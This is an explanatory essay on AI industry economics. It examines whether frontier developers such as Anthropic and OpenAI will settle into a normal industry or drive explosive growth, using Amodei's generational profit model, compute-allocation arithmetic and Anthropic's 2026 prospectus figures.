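# Will AI become an ordinary industry, or keep growing past a singularity?

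## The two endpoints and the case between them

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build large AI models and sell access to them. For several years, each new generation of models has cost a multiple of what the last one did. Costs can't keep multiplying like that forever, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about what comes next. AI may settle into an industry with ordinary profits and growth, or it may speed up research and production so much that the whole economy grows by orders of magnitude.

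In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that training costs would keep rising until one of two things happened. Training might become so expensive that models could not get any larger, leaving "a large, very profitable business". Or models might stop improving, in which case the developer would have spent heavily on a model that brought in no extra revenue. After that one-time loss, the business would return to its previous scale. Amodei left open how large the industry would be at equilibrium and whether firms would overshoot on the way there.

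Spending levels off in both of these outcomes, but the losses it causes differ. In the same conversation, Amodei mentioned a "provocative world" in which revenue keeps growing exponentially and AI developers become the world's biggest businesses within two or three years, but he did not say he expected it.

Anthropic has grown a great deal since then, but both of his questions remain open. Its revenue was running at close to $5 billion a year when he spoke. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and about $895 billion in commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup spending on that scale. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026,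 investors were still worried about whether returns would ever justify the industry's spending, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### How an AI developer spends and earns

Training is the computing work that creates a model. Inference is running the finished model for users, so its cost rises with use. Both use the same stock of specialised chips in data centres, which the industry calls compute. A generation is one model, or family of models, that a firm trains in one period and sells in the next.

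In the present phase, the scale-up, each generation of models takes a multiple of the compute and money of the last. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier (most capable) language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, mostly because of better chips. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, which would turn fivefold growth in compute into about 3.4-fold growth in cost.

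Building data centres takes capital spending, which is money put into long-lived assets, here mostly chips and the buildings around them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of it. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion. That is roughly 0.6 percent of last year's world output, which was $118 trillion according to a World Bank figure cited in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Frontier models use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, other companies' language models, and models for images or biology.

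Anthropic is the extreme case for income. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the $1.38 billion that ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives for the same quarter of 2025.

News about AI firms often quotes a run rate instead of revenue. A run rate is usually a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment firm Augment, warns that accounting standards do not define the term and that some companies annualise bookings rather than revenue. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $47 billion. Its revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, was $46 billion, close to the claimed figure. But the company took in only $33 billion over the first nine months of the year. A run rate shows what a firm would take in over a year if growth stopped today, so for a firm growing this fast it differs from both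 last year's revenue and a forecast of next year's.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, before any spending on research or training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the company's prospectus to estimate a gross margin of 85 percent for the first half of 2026, based on $16.3 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion of serving costs. A firm with a margin that high can still lose money if its next model costs enough. The effect of that cost on the accounts depends on the research share, the fraction of compute spending that goes to training and research rather than to serving customers. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's research share at 66 percent or more, counting the company's internal use of Claude.

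### What would count as a normal industry

"Normal" needs a definition that somebody could check against accounts. The normal-industry endpoint is a state in which AI developers pass four tests:

1. Their spending on new models grows no faster than their revenue.
2. They pay for research out of earnings, without fresh money from investors or lenders.
3. Their margins resemble those of established industries.
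4. Their revenue grows at close to the pace of the economy, and the economy itself grows at something like its present pace.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei describes much the same state, an equilibrium in which a developer spends roughly as much on its next model as on its current one. He expects three or perhaps four firms to survive, because entry costs so much. He expects their profits to be like those in cloud computing, where margins are neither zero nor astronomical.

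A firm can pass some of these tests in the middle of a boom. Anthropic's research and development costs have grown more slowly than its revenue, as they would in a mature business. According to Tom's Hardware, those costs rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue rose fourteenfold. The company was also close to breaking even: Financial Express reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third. But revenue growth this fast is not normal. The definition depends mainly on how the industry's growth compares with the economy's, and by that measure AI is nowhere near the ordinary-industry endpoint.

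The tests also don't measure size. AI developers could pass all four with $100 billion of revenue between them or with several trillion, which is why Amodei's question about the scale of the equilibrium matters so much to anyone who has lent them money. He told Patel he found it hard to see how the industry would not have trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. An industry of that size could still be normal in the sense used here. The endpoint also doesn't depend on the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", which is mainly about how slowly AI will change the rest of the economy.

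### Three things people mean by a singularity

On the post-singularity path, AI-driven growth takes capability and output orders of magnitude beyond the present. The usual mechanism is a loop in which AI does more of the research that improves AI, and the improved AI then does more of that research and of other research too. AI developers have started to present this loop to investors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan. That is evidence of what Anthropic intends, but it is little evidence of whether the loop will close.

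"Singularity" itself covers at least three different patterns of growth, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

In its loosest use, "singularity" just means very fast growth. Output that grows at a constant rate, however high, doubles at regular intervals. It gets very large but never becomes infinite, and no date on the curve is special.

People also use "singularity" for growth that keeps accelerating, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Output can still be finite at every date. For example, if an economy grows by 2 percent this year and the rate rises by one percentage point every year, it will be growing at 32 percent after thirty years, but its output will never become infinite.

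The strict, mathematical use is for a finite-time singularity: an equation whose solution reaches infinity at a definite date. The simplest example makes the growth rate proportional to output itself. Writing *Y* for output and *a* for a constant, the equation is

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*², with the solution *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *g*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *g*₀ = *aY*₀ is the growth rate at the start. With *g*₀ at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Real output cannot be infinite, so the fifty-year mark is where the equation has stopped describing the world. Some limit that it leaves out, such as energy or the time an experiment takes, must have taken over earlier.

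An economy can take the post-singularity path without following an equation of this kind. Steady growth of 30 percent a year multiplies output a thousandfold in about 26 years, without a mathematical singularity. But an economy might also follow the exploding equation for two doublings and then hit a limit. Its output would have quadrupled, which would be a remarkable boom but less than one order of magnitude.

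### The bounded boom

In the case between the endpoints, the economy grows at perhaps 10 to 20 percent a year, and that growth limits what anyone can spend on AI. The figures are Amodei's. He told Patel that his view falls between two others. Some people expect AI to take forever to spread through the economy, while others expect Dyson spheres (structures around the Sun that would capture its energy) almost as soon as AI can improve itself. He admitted that he was caricaturing the second view.

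Amodei argues for the cap on the grounds that compute is growing about threefold a year, and the economy will not grow nearly that fast, even with AI. If compute becomes most of what the economy produces, it can only grow as fast as the economy does. Patel objected that Amodei was treating the economy as fixed in size, even though his own forecasts have it growing fast. Amodei agreed that it would grow fast but denied that it could match the growth of compute. The existence of a cap follows almost from arithmetic, but the range of 10 to 20 percent is a judgement, and most of the disagreement about AI and growth is over whether the true number would be much lower or higher.

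Small differences in an annual rate become very large ones over a decade or two:

| Annual growth of the economy | Doubling time | Size after ten years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times | 349 years |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 4 times | 49 years |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14 times | 26 years |
| 100 percent | 1 year | 1,024 times | 10 years |

Annual growth of 2 percent is familiar in rich countries. At 15 percent, the middle of Amodei's range, world output would double about every five years, going from $118 trillion to nearly $480 trillion in ten. An AI developer whose revenue also grew at 15 percent would be growing only as fast as the economy, and its accounts might look unremarkable. The definition of a normal industry therefore has to refer to the economy's growth as well as the firm's.

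The table also shows no sharp line between a bounded boom and the post-singularity path, because how long fast growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. Growth of 15 percent a year for half a century would multiply output a thousandfold, and by then the two cases would differ mostly in how long they took to reach that level.

### Flat spending, improving models

Epoch AI's analysis of compute gives reasons to think AI could keep improving even if spending on it levels off. The leading developers have been increasing their compute about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once they can no longer increase their share, keeping up that pace would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute growth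 at the frontier slows. Progress could still continue, because constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, the chips would get better, and researchers could go on training new models with the compute they had. In Amodei's equilibrium, too, training budgets stay roughly flat while algorithms, the methods that turn compute into capability, keep improving.

If chip performance per dollar kept rising by 49 percent a year, a fixed annual budget would buy about 54 times as much computing power after ten years. That rate may overstate future gains, since it is based on a few years in which Epoch AI found that the gains came in spurts. At 30 percent a year, which Epoch AI gives as the longer historical rate, the same budget would buy about 14 times as much. Even the faster rate is far below that of the scale-up, in which training compute grows 54-fold in about two and a half years.

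## How a firm can lose money while each of its models earns a profit

Amodei's generational profit model treats each AI model as a separate investment with its own cost and income. A developer has to pay for a model before it can sell it. During the scale-up, by the time one model goes on sale, the developer is already paying for a successor that costs several times as much. Its accounts for that year combine the income from the smaller model with the cost of the larger one, so they can show a heavy loss even if every model the firm ever built earned back its own cost. Amodei has used this point to argue that AI developers are in better shape than their losses suggest.

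### Overlapping generations

Suppose a firm trains one model a year and sells it through the following year. Let *C* be the training cost of the model now on sale, which the firm paid last year. Over its selling life, that model earns a gross profit (revenue minus the cost of inference) of *k* times *C*. Meanwhile the firm trains the next model, which costs *g* times *C*. The year's cash result is the difference:

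*kC* − *gC* = (*k* − *g*)*C*

A model earns a profit if *k* is above 1, because it then brings in more than its own training cost. The firm earns a profit only if *k* is above *g*. If *k* is between 1 and *g*, each model earns a profit but the firm loses money. If *k* and *g* stay constant, *C* grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the loss grows with it.

In the example Amodei gave on Cheeky Pint, a firm spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024, while spending $1 billion on the next one. That model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while its successor costs $10 billion. Here *k* is 2 and *g* is 10. The firm loses $100 million in 2023, when it has nothing to sell, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. Its losses grow every year, even though each model brings in twice its training cost.

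Amodei left out the cost of inference and assumed that revenue covered inference and training together, so 2 is an upper limit on *k*. If inference had taken $50 million of the $200 million, *k* would be 1.5 and the 2024 loss would be $850 million. The omission barely matters when *g* is 10, but if *g* were 1.8, the same inference cost would turn a profit into a loss.

His later example, from the interview with Patel, includes inference. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run. Its gross profit is $3 billion, so *k* is 3, and the model earns a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in the year the firm collects that gross profit, it also spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

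The table below extends Amodei's figures, with *k* held at 3 while *g* falls from 10 to 3 and then to 1.2. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Training cost of the model on sale | Its revenue | Its inference cost | Training cost of the next model | Firm's cash result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 (10 times) | −7 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 (3 times) | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 30 | 36 (1.2 times) | +54 |
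| 4 | 36 | 144 | 36 | 43.2 (1.2 times) | +64.8 |

Each model earns three times its training cost, so the models are no better as investments in year 4 than in year 1. The firm's profit comes entirely from the fall in *g*. The firm becomes profitable without cutting its training budget, which is still growing by 20 percent a year at the end.

The firm in the table needs $8 billion of outside money before it breaks even. Of this, $1 billion pays for its first model and $7 billion covers its loss in year 1. If it had gone through one more tenfold step before slowing down, it would have needed $78 billion, and its first profit would have been ten times larger, at $540 billion. Each additional step multiplies both the amount at risk and the eventual profit, as long as *k* stays the same.

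Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the current growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Those figures include the compute that serves customers, so they only approximate *g*. If *k* is 3, a firm breaks even at threefold growth, while at fourfold growth it loses as much in a year as it cost to train the model on sale.

### Dividing one year's compute

Amodei gave Patel a second account, based on how a firm divides a single year's compute rather than on model generations. In his example, the firm spends $100 billion on compute in a year. Half of that compute serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half goes to training, so the firm makes a profit of $50 billion. Amodei called the numbers stylised and offered them as a projection for a year or two ahead.

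The general condition takes two lines to derive. Let *B* be the compute bill, *r* the research share, *R* the revenue and *m* the gross margin. Serving customers costs (1 − *r*)*B*. By the definition of gross margin, it also costs (1 − *m*)*R*. Setting the two equal gives *R* = (1 − *r*)*B* / (1 − *m*), and subtracting the compute bill gives

profit = *R* − *B* = *B*(*m* − *r*) / (1 − *m*)

The firm makes a profit exactly when the research share is below the gross margin. In Amodei's example, the margin is two-thirds and the research share is one-half. If training took $70 billion of the $100 billion spent on compute instead, the remaining $30 billion would support $90 billion of revenue, and the firm would lose $10 billion.

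This is the same condition as *k* > *g*, since both require gross profit to exceed spending on the next model. The firm in the table has a gross margin of 75 percent every year. In year 1 it spends $10 billion on training and $1 billion on inference, a research share of 91 percent. In year 2 the research share equals the gross margin, at 75 percent, so the firm breaks even. In year 3 the share is 55 percent.

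A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* explains why a growing firm can't keep splitting its compute evenly between research and serving customers. With a 50 percent margin, a firm that splits its compute this way breaks even as long as its total compute stays constant. But if its compute has to triple next year, and it wants to use as much for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year, it needs half of next year's total, which is one and a half times all the compute it has today. It will therefore push its research share above one-half and serve some customers through cloud companies, at a worse margin.

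Anthropic spent more on training and inference than it earned in 2025, but less than it earned in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That gives a research share of 60 percent and a margin of 40 percent. For the first half of 2026, the Tom's Hardware estimates give a research share of at least 66 percent and a margin of 85 percent. Neither comparison includes salaries or marketing.

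A firm also only partly controls the share of its computing capacity that goes to research, because it commits to that capacity a year or two ahead and demand then determines how much is left.

### Why the research share should settle somewhere in the middle

The condition is useful only if there is reason to expect the research share to stay below the margin. Amodei starts from the claim that returns to compute are roughly logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount of capability, so going from $5 billion to $50 billion of training gains as much as going from $50 billion to $500 billion. The value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to what the firm already spends.

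When Patel asked why a firm that believed in fast progress wouldn't put more than half its compute into research, Amodei gave an example. Raising the research share of a $100 billion budget from 50 to 70 percent costs $20 billion and multiplies training compute by 1.4. If the gains from compute are logarithmic, that yields about 15 percent of the gain from a tenfold increase. He thinks the $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring better engineers. Logarithmic gains also make it foolish to spend almost nothing on research, because a firm with a research share of 5 percent could double its training compute for another $5 billion, while a firm at 50 percent would need another $50 billion.

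His other reason concerns next year's budget. A firm that put all its compute into training would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. If it put everything into serving customers, its model would soon be outdated and it would lose them. Amodei concludes that research will take neither 5 percent nor 95 percent of the compute. He uses 50 percent as a placeholder and expects the true figure to vary.

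Amodei gave little evidence for the logarithmic curve beyond his own word. He mentioned that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose with the logarithm of training time, but contest scores don't measure a firm's revenue.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. A developer can often get the same performance from a larger training run with less computing per answer, or from a smaller run with more. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it can use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference without changing the quality of the answers, its total falls from 101 units to 20. Any very lopsided split leaves room for similar savings.

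More generally, let *T* be training compute and *I* inference compute, and suppose that multiplying *T* by 10^*β* allows the developer to divide *I* by 10^*α*. Moving a distance *t* along this trade-off changes total compute to

10^(*βt*)*T* + 10^(−*αt*)*I*

If the starting split is already the cheapest, the derivative at *t* = 0 must be zero, which requires *βT* = *αI*. Training's share of the total is then *α*/(*α* + *β*), which is one-half when *α* equals *β* and two-thirds when *α* is twice *β*. One side could be ten times the other only if *α* and *β* differed by a factor of ten, but the techniques Epoch AI reviewed trade the two at rates much closer to one for one.

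This argument is more precise than Amodei's but covers less. It assumes that developers can foresee demand and have not exhausted the known ways to trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. It also addresses only training runs that substitute for inference, while a research budget includes much else.

### Would a believer in transformative AI take a profit at all?

Patel had a more basic objection. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, about when Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for a great many copies of an AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. That would seem to be the best time in history to reinvest. Patel argued that a firm that takes a profit is in effect conceding that other companies have better uses for the money. If Amodei believed his own forecast, Anthropic would put everything it earned into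 more compute and research.

Amodei replied in part that profit in this industry depends mostly on forecasting, because a firm makes money in years when demand exceeds what it planned for. He also stressed that by logarithmic returns he meant returns beyond the first $50 billion a year. Patel answered that even the diminished return on a genius could be quite high.

Patel has the stronger argument here. If returns to research are logarithmic, an extra dollar gains a tenth as much when a firm spends $50 billion a year as when it spends $5 billion. That could still be far more than shareholders would earn by investing the dollar elsewhere. Diminishing returns mean only that each dollar gains less than the last, so to show that a firm should stop, Amodei would need to compare the return on research with the return on other uses of the money.

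Amodei's arguments against extreme research shares do not show that the share will fall below the gross margin. In his own example, a firm with a research share of two-thirds would reinvest its whole gross profit. It would have customers and revenue, and its research share would be far below 95 percent, but it would make no profit. Amodei predicts that research shares will settle below gross margins, but this depends on how hard rivals push up each other's research budgets and how long investors will fund a share above the margin, neither of which his reasoning about compute settles.

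The reply better answers the literal version of the objection, in which the firm spends everything on research and stops serving customers. Even a firm certain that transformative AI was coming would need income to pay for compute until it arrived, and a firm that borrowed in the expectation of an early arrival could go bankrupt if it came a year late. Patel accepted that this caution was sensible, but said it made the most sense for someone who thought the geniuses were a long way off. Amodei denied that this was his view.

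### What goes into *k*

A single figure for each model's return combines the effects of how long the model sells, which costs the firm assigns to it, and how much customers will pay for a better model.

The selling life matters because training is a one-time cost, while gross profit comes in monthly. In Amodei's second example, a gross profit of $3 billion over twelve months is $250 million a month, so the model recovers its training cost in four months. If a rival overtook it after three months and its customers left, *k* would be 0.75 instead of 3, and the model would lose money however much the growth of training costs slowed. On Cheeky Pint, Collison suggested payback times of nine to twelve months, but Amodei declined to confirm any figure.

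Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated the equivalent figures for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship for four months in 2025. Data for the model alone did not exist, so they counted all of OpenAI's products over those months. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so *k* was 0.4. At the same monthly gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three.

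AI models generally seem to sell for only a short time. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways* (2026), attributes over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue to model versions less than about six months old. Research is therefore closer to a running cost for Anthropic than for a conventional software company, which can sell what it has built for years. But new versions may share much of their development, so Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to recover the cost of an entirely new model every six months.

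The post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* points out that a short selling life is a problem for one firm but can't be one for the whole industry. If no developer can afford to build the next generation of models, the current generation isn't overtaken and stays on sale until it has earned back its cost. A fall in *g* across the industry therefore lengthens selling lives, which tends to raise *k*. Profit would then come sooner than in the table above, unless rivals with similar models competed the margin away first.

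The choice of which costs to count can change *k* even more than the selling life does. Gross profit leaves out salaries, marketing and administration, which Sevilla and colleagues put at about $1.7 billion over GPT-5's four months, nearly all of the $2 billion. If *F* is the total of these costs, the firm's profit becomes (*k* − *g*)*C* − *F*, so it can lose money even when *k* exceeds *g*. How to classify the cost of serving free users is also a judgement call. They accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025, and moving that cost from inference to marketing would nearly double GPT-5's gross profit without changing how much cash the firm has.

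"Training cost" can also be defined narrowly or broadly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on the runs that produced their released models with their total spending on research computing. The final runs made up about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they made up about 12 and 23 percent, though those estimates have wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models that were never released.

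Amodei's illustrative $1 billion could cover only the final training run or all the research behind the model. If it covers only the final run, and that run is a tenth of the total, the real investment was $10 billion and the $3 billion of gross profit gives a *k* of 0.3. But charging all the research to one model isn't obviously right. Sevilla and colleagues found no clear way to decide whether to charge GPT-5 for part of the cost of earlier reasoning models or failed experiments, and some of the work they did charge to it will probably also help GPT-6.

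Whether each model earns a profit depends on these accounting choices. GPT-5 would be profitable under a narrow enough definition of training cost. The firm's cash result stays the same however an accountant spreads research costs over models, because it is the money from customers minus the cost of serving them and the cost of all research, if the firm has no other spending.

The last assumption is that *k* stays the same as models become more expensive to train, which requires customers to pay in proportion to training cost. Amodei told Cheeky Pint that this had held so far. He said that ten times the spending might turn a model from a smart undergraduate into a smart PhD student, which a pharmaceutical company would often value about ten times as much. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay written for a prize that Patel ran, argues that this is unlikely to last. It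 predicts that open competitors will catch up with frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and that many firms will prefer a slightly less intelligent model at a much lower price. It suggests that developers keep their best models to themselves and use them in businesses such as financial trading, where an advantage is worth more when fewer people have it.

Amodei's own arguments are in tension here. If each tenfold increase in training adds one step of capability, and customers pay ten times as much for each step, then revenue rises in proportion to spending and *k* stays constant. But then a dollar of research is worth as much at $50 billion a year as at $5 billion, and the case for holding back on research loses its force. If the dollar is worth less at $50 billion, revenue must be rising more slowly than training costs, and *k* must be falling. Both arguments could be true at different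 scales, with customers paying in proportion up to some point and less beyond it.

The table would end differently if *k* fell. If the first model again costs $1 billion and earns a gross profit of $3 billion, but each tenfold increase in training cost raises gross profit only fivefold, the $10 billion model earns $15 billion and the $100 billion model earns $75 billion. *k* then falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.75. At that point the firm would lose $25 billion a year even if its next model also cost $100 billion.

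## What company accounts show so far

Until October 2026, anyone checking Amodei's account of AI profits had to rely on leaks, outside estimates and his own simplified examples. On 26 October, Anthropic became the first stand-alone frontier developer to publish its accounts when it released its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must issue before selling shares to the American public. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), written as trading in the shares began on 19 November, still relies on those results.

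### Anthropic's results

The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from Financial Express, including its report on the November amendment, and from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. "About" marks a value calculated from other reported figures, such as half-year totals.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
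| 2023 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.39 | – | −2.98 | – |
| 2025 | 4.59 | – | −8.06 | −41.97 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | about 3.4 | about −1.67 | about −14.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | about 5.6 | +0.97 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | −0.57 | −23.29 |

The company's revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. It made its first operating profit (revenue minus all the costs of running the business) in the second quarter of 2026, at $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 47 percent, but the compute bill rose by more than 75 percent. Revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

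Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and it expects to use more of it soon. It also recorded about $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

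The donation charge matters more than Anthropic's explanation suggests. The operating result worsened by $1.54 billion between the two quarters, which is less than the charge. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter, assuming that quarter had no similar charge. The higher cost of compute is clearer in the adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and share-based pay and fell from 19 to 15 percent.

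Reports differ on these adjusted margins, partly because they cover different periods. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives about 10 percent for the first half of 2026, which combines a loss-making first quarter with a second quarter at 19 percent. The third quarter's 15 percent was therefore a decline from the second quarter. Mowshowitz, writing before the amendment, cited a Bloomberg figure of 11 percent for the third quarter. The 15 percent in the filing covers the same quarter and is the better figure.

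Anthropic's cash position is stronger than its operating result. Sacra reports that operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. One reason is that pay in shares counts as an expense but takes no cash. The company also rents most of its computing capacity, so it spends little on buildings and equipment. OnlyCFO puts its capital spending at $482 million for the first half of the year. On a cash basis, Anthropic paid for its research out of earnings over those nine months, which is one of the four tests of a normal industry. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. Most of the money was being held for future computing bills.

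### Why the net loss is so much larger

Over the same nine months, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion and a net loss of $104 billion. Most of the gap, $94.3 billion, comes from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion for notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's valuation then triples, the notes are worth $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the notes as a debt, so the company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* also reports charges of this kind of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, which grew because Anthropic's valuation rose.

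The revaluation affects how ownership of the firm is divided between the noteholders and everyone else. It does not affect training costs or revenue from customers, so the operating result is the better guide to whether the business is profitable. About $8.5 billion of the net loss comes from other non-operating items, which the press coverage does not break down.

### Is the research share below the gross margin?

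A firm's revenue covers its compute only if its research share is below its gross margin. Anthropic does not publish its research share. Its filing gives the total compute bill and the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, but describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware estimated the research figure by starting with the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 and subtracting $2.38 billion for paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million for free users. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

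The condition holds exactly when revenue exceeds the compute bill, so testing it doesn't require the split. The filing gives both numbers. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill in the first half of 2026 and again in the third quarter, when the difference was $7.1 billion.

Anthropic still made an operating loss in that quarter because its costs other than compute, which the condition leaves out, exceeded the revenue left after paying for compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives total operating expenses of $17.5 billion. About $7.7 billion of that was for salaries, marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and the donation charge.

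Without a split of third-quarter compute spending between research and serving customers, we can't tell why revenue per dollar of compute fell. If the gross margin stayed at 85 percent, serving customers cost about $2.5 billion and the research share was 74 percent. If serving customers cost $5 billion, because Anthropic used expensive short-term capacity to meet demand, the gross margin was about 71 percent and the research share 49 percent. Total compute spending is the same in both cases, but in the first Anthropic could restore its profit by slowing its research, while in the second its core business has become less profitable.

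The 85 percent margin also depends on how Anthropic classifies its costs. Anthropic counts fees to cloud resellers as sales and marketing, and Tom's Hardware calculates that subtracting partner fees and marketing as well would leave 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic counts model development as research. OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic's models go out of date quickly, and calculates that treating half of research and development as a cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to 55.5 percent. OnlyCFO says that half is an arbitrary choice, but some of that spending is clearly necessary just to keep existing customers.

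### Have any models paid for themselves?

Sevilla and colleagues have made the most detailed outside attempt so far to work out whether a particular model earned back its development cost. They estimate that GPT-5 cost $5 billion to develop and earned back only $2 billion of that during its four months as OpenAI's flagship.

The revenue estimate follows an exponential curve between OpenAI's first billion-dollar month, in July 2025, and its revenue of about $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year. The inference estimate starts from a report that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33 percent on compute in 2025, which implies $8.8 billion of inference costs on revenue of $13.1 billion. The calculation assigns part of this to GPT-5's months in proportion to revenue, then adds $200 million of other computing costs. Repeating it with many randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs gave a gross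 margin of about 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 25 to 45 percent.

The researchers allocated inference costs in proportion to revenue, so their margin for GPT-5 is almost bound to match OpenAI's margin for the whole year. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5 was more or less profitable to run than earlier models. For the development cost, the researchers assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development that year, and they counted four months of that spending.

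A March 2026 revision of the study, based on new information and comments from people familiar with the matter, raised the estimate of inference costs, which lowered the gross margin. It also removed free users' compute from the estimate of marketing costs. The revised study leaves out OpenAI's agreement to pay Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, treating this as a division of profit rather than a cost. Including it would have left OpenAI with $1.2 billion less.

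A cruder test gives a better result for Anthropic. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $13.9 billion, based on figures from Tom's Hardware. That exceeded its total operating costs for all of 2025, which were about $12.6 billion, including serving customers and marketing. It was also 3.4 times the 2025 cost of training compute alone, which Epoch AI estimated at $4.1 billion.

This test makes Anthropic look better than it should, because some of the models it sold in the first half of 2026 were still in development that year. OnlyCFO's calculation implies that research and development cost about $9.7 billion in those six months, some of it for models already on sale by June. Demand also exceeded the available compute, which helped Anthropic charge high prices. Even so, these accounts are the best evidence yet for Amodei's claim that a generation of models can repay its cost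 quickly, though GPT-5 did not.

### OpenAI's projections

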